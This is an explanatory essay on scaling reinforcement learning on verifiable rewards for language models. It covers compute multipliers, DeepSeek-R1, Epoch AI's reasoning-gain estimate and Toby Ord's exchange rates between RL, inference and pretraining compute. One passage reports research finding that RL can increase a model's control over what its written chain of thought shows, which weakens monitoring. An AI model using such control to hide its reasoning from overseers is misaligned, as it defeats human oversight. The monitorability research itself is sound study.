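# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards have its own scaling curve?

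## Compute scaling, compute multipliers and RL on checkable tasks

Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Later stages make the model useful, and until 2024 they used little compute by comparison. Reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable rewards changed that. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises, a program checks each result, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct results more likely. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained this way, and other developers soon followed.

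Researchers can forecast the returns to pretraining fairly well, but they have much less evidence for RL and disagree about how to count it. Some treat RL as a better training recipe, equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by a fixed factor. Others treat it as a second thing to scale, with its own curve of returns, where early gains are large and take little compute but later gains may be smaller. Forecasts depend on this choice because a fixed multiplier improves models only once, while a second curve would allow further gains for as long as developers can afford more RL compute.

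### Pretraining scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on varying amounts of text. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell as a power law in compute, roughly L ∝ C^(−0.05), across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%.

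Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains the usual estimate, C = 6ND, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves, but they noted that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Some of the uncertainty in text is irreducible, so later formulas include a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor and α sets how quickly the loss approaches it as compute C grows. Plotting L(C) − L∞ against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α. The slope varies between experimental regimes, so the book treats the law as a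 local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

Users care about what a model can do, and test scores track loss less closely than loss tracks compute. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Kaplan paper and now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a hypothetical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. In it, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. These returns are log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, here 20. At this rate a $10 billion model would score 100%, so the true curve has to flatten before then. The log-linear approximation is reasonable in the middle of a test's range, and most calculations with compute multipliers rely on it.

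### One step of RL on verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for the later stages of training, gave the method its name. The method gives an answer a fixed reward if a checking function finds it correct, and no reward otherwise. For school maths, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has enough detail to follow a single step. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a pretrained model and applied nothing but RL to it, which produced an experimental model named R1-Zero. One training step went as follows:

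1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all.
2. A program checked every answer. For maths it compared the final result with the known one, and for code it ran the answer against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did the required format.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same question, and divided the difference by their standard deviation.
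4. It then adjusted the model's parameters so that above-average answers became more probable and below-average ones less so, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes harder towards each right answer than away from each wrong one.

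If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore works only on questions that the model gets right some of the time. A stronger pretrained model has more such questions among the hard ones, which is one reason to expect pretraining and RL to interact. Wolfe notes that as a run goes on, the model gets more questions right on every attempt, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. Developers can filter those questions out or add harder ones, but the model can learn only a limited amount from a fixed set of tasks.

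DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Wolfe quotes an estimate that the RL stage used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. That is a large gain for little training compute, but AIME problems closely resemble the tasks that DeepSeek rewarded, so the gain reflects mathematical ability more than general ability. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, and performance jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Part of the improvement therefore comes from inference compute, which is needed again for every question.

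### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

Researchers usually compare a gain like that with the gain from training a bigger model by converting both into compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call an algorithm two times better than another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed for the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

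Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, extended the idea to techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as tool use and better prompting. They record the score of a model trained with compute C, then the higher score it reaches with the technique added at the same C. They then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the higher score without the technique. The compute multiplier, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, is C′/C.

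In Amodei's round figures, the old recipe scores 40% for $10 million and 60% for $100 million. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 achieves the same scores for $5 million and $50 million. On a plot of score against the logarithm of cost, the multiplier shifts the whole line left by log10(2), or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, without changing its slope. A developer who still spends $10 million now has an effective compute of $20 million and scores about 46%, a gain of 0.3 × 20 points, or 6 points.

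That picture assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale, which a single measurement cannot establish. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead use a function f(C) that gives the multiplier at each level of compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one loss threshold and 29 times more efficient at a stricter one, because its loss falls faster as compute grows, with a fitted exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. Changing the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) barely changed the exponent, so a constant multiplier describes that change well.

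When the slopes differ, the multiplier also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues study increasingly large Transformers with one further improvement and find that their advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The same models' advantage over a plain Transformer stays at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful to someone who already has a plain Transformer.

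These results come from small models, of 29 million parameters or fewer, and the extrapolations are fragile. The paper's central estimate is that methods improved 3,360-fold by 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can lower that estimate to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold, even with the curve anchored to the measured data. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either, because Ho and colleagues found that models in which progress changes the scaling exponents fitted almost as well as the constant-multiplier model they preferred.

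Gundlach and colleagues leave RL outside their scope. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reported that no study yet provides a clean function from compute to multiplier for RL on verifiable rewards. The essay's guess is that the multiplier varies with scale, because RL needs a certain success rate before it works and levels off much lower on small models, but it calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

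### Shifting the curve and shifting the paradigm

Amodei's essay distinguishes three drivers of AI progress, including scaling and what he calls shifting the curve. Scaling means spending more to move along the curve. Shifting the curve means finding a better architecture or more efficient hardware, which acts as a compute multiplier. He reports that every leading company finds many small multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. He says companies use these gains to train better models, while spending as much as before or more.

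The remaining one, shifting the paradigm, changes what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 that was mainly pretraining. In 2024 RL on chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer) became a new focus, and Amodei described it as having its own scaling curve, with developers still near the bottom. He wrote that every company was spending little on the RL stage and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He expected companies to raise that spending quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Until then, several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply, a situation he called a "crossover point."

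The claim about $1 million covers only one tenfold step in spending, at the very bottom of the curve. The step from $100 million to $1 billion may or may not bring as much, and Amodei gave no measurements. He limited the gains to "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and competitive programming, and to reasoning that resembles them. He was also arguing for export controls on chips, and that argument is stronger if cheap gains run out and later ones take a great deal of hardware. Still, it is useful to distinguish between RL as a curve shift, which a single number describes, and RL as a new quantity to scale, whose effect depends on how much of it a developer buys.

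### From two slopes to a multiplier

A small formula shows when the two descriptions agree. Suppose that returns to both kinds of compute are log-linear and simply add up:

score = a·log10(P) + b·log10(R) + constant

Here P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. Each tenfold increase in P adds a points, and each tenfold increase in R adds b points. Now multiply R by some factor k. The score rises by b·log10(k). To get the same rise from pretraining, a developer would have to multiply P by a factor m such that a·log10(m) = b·log10(k), which gives

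m = k^(b/a)

If a = 10, b = 5 and k = 100, a hundredfold increase in RL compute adds 5 × 2 = 10 points. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute also adds 10 points, which matches the formula's result of 100^(5/10) = 10. The exchange rate is a/b = 2, so two orders of magnitude of RL compute add as many points as one order of magnitude of pretraining compute.

The result does not depend on P. A one-off hundredfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to ten times the pretraining compute for small and large models alike, so it is a constant multiplier and a true sideways shift. An RL stage that saturates can have the same effect. If RL adds 10 points to any pretrained model and then stops helping, its multiplier is 10^(10/10) = 10 at every scale, regardless of the shape of the curve up to those 10 points.

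Developers do not have to stop after one increase, though. Suppose they let RL take a fixed share of a growing budget C. Then P and R both grow in proportion to C, and

score = (a + b)·log10(C) + constant

Each tenfold increase in the budget now adds 15 points instead of 10. A sideways shift of the line can't produce this steeper slope, so a multiplier calculated at one budget won't hold at another. The table compares a developer who spends half of each budget on RL with one who holds RL at $1 million and spends the rest on pretraining. It uses the same slopes, measures P and R in millions of dollars, and sets the constant to zero.

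| Total budget, half on RL | Score | Budget for the same score with RL held at $1 million | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 30 | about $1 billion | 5 |
| $2 billion | 45 | about $32 billion | 16 |
| $20 billion | 60 | about $1 trillion | 50 |

The multiplier grows by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, with every tenfold increase in the budget. In general, it grows as C^(b/a). A multiplier measured at $200 million would therefore be ten times too small at $20 billion.

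The same formula also produces a burst of progress that looks like the steep part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. If a lab starts with $100 million of pretraining and $1 million of RL, raising RL to $100 million roughly doubles the total cost and adds 10 points. The next doubling of the total, with both halves growing together, adds only 4.5 points. Each tenfold increase in RL compute still adds 5 points, but RL can no longer grow a hundredfold while the total cost only doubles. A slowdown per dollar or per year is therefore weak evidence that returns to RL compute are flattening.

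### When no multiplier exists

In the formula, enough pretraining compute reaches any score as long as a is above zero, so a finite multiplier always exists. On real tests, scores may level off. Suppose models without RL score 40, 45 and 47.5 at three compute levels, each ten times the last, and every further tenfold increase also halves the remaining distance to 50. If a model with RL scores 60, no amount of pretraining compute alone can match it, so no finite multiplier exists. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case in their formal definitions. Where a method's performance plateaus, the function f may be undefined at some thresholds, or informally require "infinite" compute.

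A very small a gives nearly the same result. With a = 1, b = 5 and k = 100, the multiplier is 100^5, or ten billion, which is finite but implies a training run that nobody will ever carry out. Estimates for earlier techniques are already extreme. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training models to follow instructions, had a multiplier of more than 3,900 on instruction following and no gain on many other language tests. Such figures are often lower bounds, because even the larger models that researchers found for comparison, trained without the technique, scored worse. A large multiplier on a single test may mean that the technique saves a lot of compute, or that pretraining was never a practical way to gain that skill.

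The simple sum of two terms can also fail because gains from enhancements and gains from scale may compound. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility and note that chain-of-thought prompting typically helps bigger models more. If the ceiling of an RL run also rises with the size of the pretrained model, then pretraining compute improves performance both directly and by raising that ceiling. The multiplier then grows with scale even if every RL run eventually flattens. Telling these cases apart takes results at several levels of both pretraining and RL compute, not just a single before-and-after comparison.

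For any measured gain from RL, the question is which of these descriptions fits:

1. The gain is worth the same multiple of pretraining compute at every budget, so RL has moved the old curve sideways.
2. The multiple grows with the budget, so RL has made the curve steeper.
3. Pretraining alone would never reach the score, so no finite multiple exists.

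## Epoch AI's estimate of the reasoning gain as a compute multiplier

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg made the most direct attempt to measure such a multiple in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. They estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. Their central estimate is about 10 times as much as it used, with a range from no increase to 100 times.

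### From a score gap to a multiple of compute

The number they report is the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues defined. Ho and Berg worked it out in five steps:

1. They collected the training compute and test scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They fitted an S-curve to those points, which gives an expected score for any amount of pretraining compute.
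3. They chose a pair of models and assumed that one was the reasoning version of the other.
4. They took the reasoning model's score and read the curve backwards, to find how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need for that score.
5. They divided the result by the compute that went into the ordinary model of the pair.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, this gave a multiplier of about 9 for o1 at its highest reasoning setting. Ho and Berg think these reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, which would make the gain very large relative to the compute added.

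The fourth step is sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose an ordinary model scores 50%, and the fitted logistic curve predicts 75% with ten times the compute, 90% with a hundred times and about 96% with a thousand times. A reasoning model that scores 90% then gets a multiplier of 100, and one that scores 96% gets 1,000. On a small test, that six-point difference can be noise. Ho and Berg also warn that a very large multiplier may describe a purely fictional training run, because there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

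A different error lowers the estimated multiplier. Newer models in a family have better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve rises faster than it would from compute alone. This makes the extra compute needed to reach o1's score look smaller than it is.

### How far the number moves

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. They compared GPT-4o with several settings of o1 and its successor, o3. They also compared two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. Both families gave multipliers between 1 and 100, centred on about 10.

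That is little evidence. Ho and Berg had too few data points for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families, and no compute estimates for Gemini. They also had to guess at the pairs, and they call GPT-4o and o3 the most speculative one because OpenAI may have built o3 from a later model, GPT-4.1. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 help a little, because they show that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so whichever model o3 came from, better pretraining probably explains little of its lead.

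The multiplier also varies between tests. With a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens, Sonnet 3.7 had a multiplier four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH level 5, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH level 5. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview brought minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing, which implies a multiplier of about 1 for those tasks.

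About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Ho and Berg tentatively suggest that gains are largest where a program can check the answer. Reasoning models barely improved on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photo was taken. But they beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Later data point the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models, so the analysis could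 have missed a modest acceleration.

Ho and Berg think a tenfold gain plausibly exceeds the gain from the Transformer on these tests, although Gundlach and colleagues' figures for the Transformer, 7.9 and 29, fall on either side of ten. For pretraining, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public recipes and text collections. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a broader measure, how fast the training compute needed for a given capability level falls, whatever the cause. If that rate is 60× per year, a tenfold gain takes about seven months.

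### Ord's split between better answers and longer ones

A reasoning model also writes far more than an ordinary one, and Ho and Berg's multiplier counts only training compute. They knew this was a weakness and used the Claude pair to try to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. Users can switch off Sonnet 3.7's extended thinking, so Ho and Berg calculated one multiplier with it off and others with it on, then divided the multipliers with it on by the one with it off. Training and longer reasoning contributed roughly equal factors, so if the whole multiplier is 10, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

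Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, replied in October 2025 that this overstates the gain from training. Even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer output. To compare the models at equal length, Ord used the same data to plot score against the number of output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Sonnet 3.7's settings lay close to a straight line, and Sonnet 3.6 was slightly below it. The vertical distance from Sonnet 3.6 to the line is the gain from RL at a fixed output length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

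| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times the length of Sonnet 3.6's answers. Ord notes that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, and that using one inflates the Mock AIME figure. With an S-shaped curve, the gain at equal length was still the smaller of the two.

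His charts turn the multiplier into a function of answer length. On MATH level 5, 28 points for a 30-fold increase in tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase. If the model may write T times as much as Sonnet 3.6, its gain is roughly 6 + 19·log10(T) points. To convert points into pretraining compute, suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth 20 points, as in Amodei's made-up example. Then

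multiplier = 10^((6 + 19·log10(T)) / 20)

This gives a multiplier of about 2 at equal length (T = 1), 4 at twice the length, 18 at ten times and 50 at thirty times. The 20 is an assumption, and a different value would change every figure, but the multiplier climbs steeply with T for any plausible value. The same two models on the same test can therefore have a multiplier of 2 or 50, depending on how long an answer the user is willing to pay for.

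Ord says that RL teaches the model to use long chains of thought productively, so the 28 points need both the RL and the tokens. The table therefore doesn't show that RL did little. Ord's charts have only one point for Sonnet 3.6 on each test, so we can't tell how well it would do if it were pushed to write 30 times as much. If it would gain almost nothing, RL caused nearly all of the improvement, and inference compute is the running cost of using it. The split shows who pays for the compute and when, but it is much weaker evidence about what caused the gain.

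### Objections to the split

Critics of Ord's analysis say that comparing two public models doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because Anthropic may also have changed the pretrained model or other parts of post-training between the two releases, and the test settings may differ. Ord answers that if Sonnet 3.7 started from a better pretrained model, then part of the small gain at equal length isn't due to RL either, which strengthens his conclusion. That doesn't address the other differences. For instance, if Sonnet 3.6 had already gone through some RL, the comparison would understate what RL adds. Only the companies can run an experiment in which RL is the only difference.

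The other main objection is to the claim that the gain will always require longer reasoning. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train a cheaper model on them, a process called distillation. The cheaper model then reproduces some of the gain with fewer tokens. DeepSeek has already done this. Ho and Berg left its models out partly because DeepSeek-V3, nominally the non-reasoning model of the pair, had some training on output from an earlier version of the reasoning model R1.

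The extra cost does seem to shrink over time, though not only for this reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, a score that costs 30 times as much as a short answer today would fall to the short answer's current price in one and a half to two years. But the paper also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models, so users who want the best available score keep paying for long reasoning.

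Both objections limit how far Ord's percentages generalise, but neither justifies a multiplier that ignores answer length. Distillation and falling prices change the cost of tokens over time, and Ho and Berg's figure omits that cost.

### What pretraining improves and what RL improves

A multiplier of 10 implies that a model with RL is interchangeable with one that had ten times the pretraining compute. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found reason to doubt this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), a study of how far humans can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought. They measured how well a model solves problems without writing out any steps and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models whose pretrained versions had lower perplexity, and so lower loss, reasoned better without written steps, and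 some architecture changes also helped. RL and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence that perplexity is linked to reasoning without written steps.

Two models could both score 75% on a maths test, one through ten times the pretraining compute and the other through RL. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that the heavily pretrained model would do better if neither could write out its reasoning. The difference between the two kinds of training isn't clear-cut, though, because RL adds 4 to 9 points in Ord's data even when the answers are no longer than before.

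Researchers also disagree about whether pretraining or later training matters more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the same OpenAI figures, though the models are almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The two views are compatible if RL draws out abilities acquired in pretraining, but Mowshowitz's observation then implies that there was a lot to draw out. Ord suspects that the flat stretch between the two models is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it measured perplexity on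 a small amount of data.

Comparisons of newer models will be harder to interpret, because a before-and-after pair from 2026 is likely to contain a real pretraining gain as well as an RL gain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

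### Where one number is enough

Ho and Berg's estimate works well for the choice developers faced around the end of 2024. They could improve a model's score on a maths or science test by spending up to 20% more on reasoning training or by paying for a pretraining run ten times larger. RL was clearly the better buy, even on Ord's accounting, where the multiplier at equal answer length might be only about 2. A single number is fair for this purpose as long as it is reported with the test and the token limit, and the scores are well below the top of the curve.

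The compute multiplier means much less for skills that pretraining alone barely improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RL on verifiable rewards among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. A reader replied that they can be quantified, because a much smaller model with RL matches a larger one without it. This holds for scores that a larger pretrained model would eventually reach. But the same reader credits RL with advanced mathematics and agentic tool use that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and there may be no amount of pretraining compute that would produce those skills.

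A single number is also a poor basis for forecasts. Ho and Berg expected high returns to reasoning for at least another year because the method was new and had room to scale, neither of which follows from the 10x estimate. Some later evidence suggests that the gains did continue. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov fitted a model to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released over 18 months. Among models with the same pretraining perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval: 35% to 75%) the pace of the best such models overall. A one-off multiplier would have raised these models' scores once, without the continued rise.

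However, Ivanov's trend runs over calendar time, so it combines every improvement made outside pretraining, including RL compute, RL methods, distillation and longer answers. Ord replied that the missing measurement was how another tenfold increase in RL changes the line of score against tokens. He expected the increase to move the line up or to the left and to make even longer chains of thought useful, but he had no data on the size of either effect.

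## OpenAI's o1 and o3 training curves and Toby Ord's exchange rate

Ord found much of the missing data in charts that OpenAI had already published. Later in October 2025, he used them in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* to estimate how much RL compute it takes to match a gain from more inference or pretraining compute. He estimated that a developer needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, and a million times more to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining compute. He based these estimates on a handful of points from OpenAI's charts and a conversion from older work on other systems.

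### The two charts

The o1 chart comes from *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 post in which OpenAI introduced the model. The chart's two panels plot o1's pass@1 on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. The left panel varies the compute used for RL, and the right panel varies the compute the model uses to think about each question. In both, the points climb in a roughly straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. It also wrote that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but did not describe them.

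Without numbers on the compute axis, a slope means very little, because the same line could cover a tenfold increase or a millionfold one. Ord judged from the unlabelled chart that each panel covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. In November he added to his essay a version of the chart that OpenAI had shown in 2025 with relative compute marked on the axes, and it confirmed his estimate. OpenAI has not published the absolute amounts.

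OpenAI showed a longer training curve in the launch video for o3 in April 2025. It follows o1 over three orders of magnitude of RL compute and o3 over a fourth, on a different version of the AIME. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale RL follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as GPT pretraining, and that the company still saw clear gains after pushing "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning."

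### Reading the slopes

On the o1 chart, Ord reads a rise from about 33% to 66% for 100 times more RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% for 100 times more inference compute. On the o3 chart, 10,000 times more RL compute raises the score from about 26% to 88%. The table lists the slopes from these readings. Its last two columns give the exchange rate, which is how many orders of magnitude of RL compute match one order of magnitude of inference compute. One column assumes straight lines. The other assumes logistic S-curves through the same end points, because points are harder to gain near 0% and 100%.

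| Compute scaled up | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase | Exchange rate, straight lines | Exchange rate, S-curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| RL, o1 | 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| RL, o1 and o3 | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Ord rounds all of this to 2, which is fair. His estimate that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute is rougher than it looks. The same increase takes about 4,300 times more at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and about 11,000 times more on an S-curve.

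Ord also checks the exchange rate without using the training curves. If the rate is 2, ten times as much RL compute is worth 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, times as much inference. OpenAI's plots of score against tokens show o3 reaching the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens, as expected from an exchange rate of 2. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. The GPT-5 result is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute and Ord assumes it was ten times o3's because that fits the result.

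Two problems could make RL look better than it is in these readings. OpenAI gave no answer lengths for the points on the training curves. If the model wrote longer answers as training went on, as DeepSeek's did, then part of the RL slope comes from extra inference compute, and RL at a fixed answer length helps less than Ord estimates. OpenAI also taught o3 to use tools and presumably improved its methods between the two models, so some of the gain attributed to RL compute in the o3 points may have come from those changes.

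The inference slope also varies with the model, the test and the way the compute is used. Ord finds the same climb, from 20% to 80% for 100 times more inference, for Sonnet 3.7 on Mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but notes that other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or rise more slowly. All of these cases involve longer chains of thought, and other ways of using inference compute do worse. At launch, o1 solved 74% of AIME problems in a single attempt, 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. On an S-curve, each tenfold increase in attempts brings a little over a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in thinking length. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore helps more than a tenfold increase in attempts, with an exchange rate of about 0.75.

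In a 2026 comment, Ord guessed that the gains from longer thinking also slow, with the slope of the inference line falling slightly beyond about a million tokens. A model that has filled its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) has to continue from a summary of its reasoning.

### From inference compute to pretraining compute

OpenAI's charts contain no pretraining curve, so Ord needed a second conversion. He took it from Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI. By his reading, both estimate that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training. That is three orders of magnitude for two, or 1.5 for one. His chain then runs:

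1. One order of magnitude of inference compute is worth two of RL compute.
2. One order of magnitude of pretraining compute is worth 1.5 of inference compute.
3. One order of magnitude of pretraining compute is therefore worth 1.5 × 2 = 3 of RL compute.
4. A hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the size of each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4, is two orders of magnitude, so it is worth six of RL compute, or a factor of 1,000,000.

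The second step is the weakest. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, so it plays better with either more training or more search at each move. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute made up for a 15-fold cut in search. At that rate, 100 times more training would make up for a 225-fold (15²) cut in search, well short of 1,000.

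A bigger difficulty is that AlphaZero has no pretraining. It learns entirely by playing against itself, so all the training compute in Jones's trade-off is RL compute. In Hex, a tenfold increase in RL was worth slightly more than a tenfold increase in inference, whereas Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that it is worth much less. One likely reason is that Jones used bigger networks as well as longer runs. Each network followed an S-curve to a plateau, but the best result across all the networks kept rising until it reached perfect play.

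OpenAI labelled the left panel of the o1 chart as accuracy during training, so its points are probably snapshots of one run on one model. A snapshot from 1% of the way through a run isn't necessarily the best model that a developer could train with 1% of the compute, and accuracy may flatten in that run when it would not in a run on a larger model.

Villalobos and Atkinson studied several techniques for trading between training and inference compute, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results. The ratios vary a lot, but their rule of thumb is that one order of magnitude of training compute trades for "somewhat more than 1" order of magnitude of inference compute. Most of the trades stop working after one or two orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson have no figure for chain of thought, which is the kind of inference in the o1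 chart.

The table keeps Ord's rate of 2 between RL and inference and varies only the second step.

| Basis for the second step | Inference orders per pretraining order | RL orders per pretraining order | RL increase worth 100x pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search in games | 1 | 2 | 10,000x |
| Jones, Hex | 1.18 | 2.35 | about 50,000x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts that are costly to check | 1.45 | 2.9 | about 630,000x |
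| Ord's round figure | 1.5 | 3 | 1,000,000x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts that are cheap to check | 2 | 4 | 100,000,000x |

They also looked at training a smaller model on more text than is standard, which gives a ratio of only about 0.6. That is a deliberately inefficient use of pretraining compute, so the ratio is a poor guide to the value of ordinary scaling.

The figure of a million is therefore one value in a range that spans four orders of magnitude. The third column varies less, between 2 and 4. If Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts is right, RL compute scales worse than pretraining compute in every row.

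### An exponent of one third

The two-slope formula from earlier gives a multiplier of m = k^(b/a) for a k-fold increase in RL compute, where a and b are the slopes for pretraining and RL. Ord's figures make a/b equal to 3, so

m = k^(1/3)

Ten times more RL compute gives m = 2.2, a hundred times gives 4.6, a thousand times gives 10, ten thousand times gives 22, and a million times gives the 100 in Ord's chain. On these numbers, m depends on how much RL compute the developer has added, while the exchange rate stays fixed at 3.

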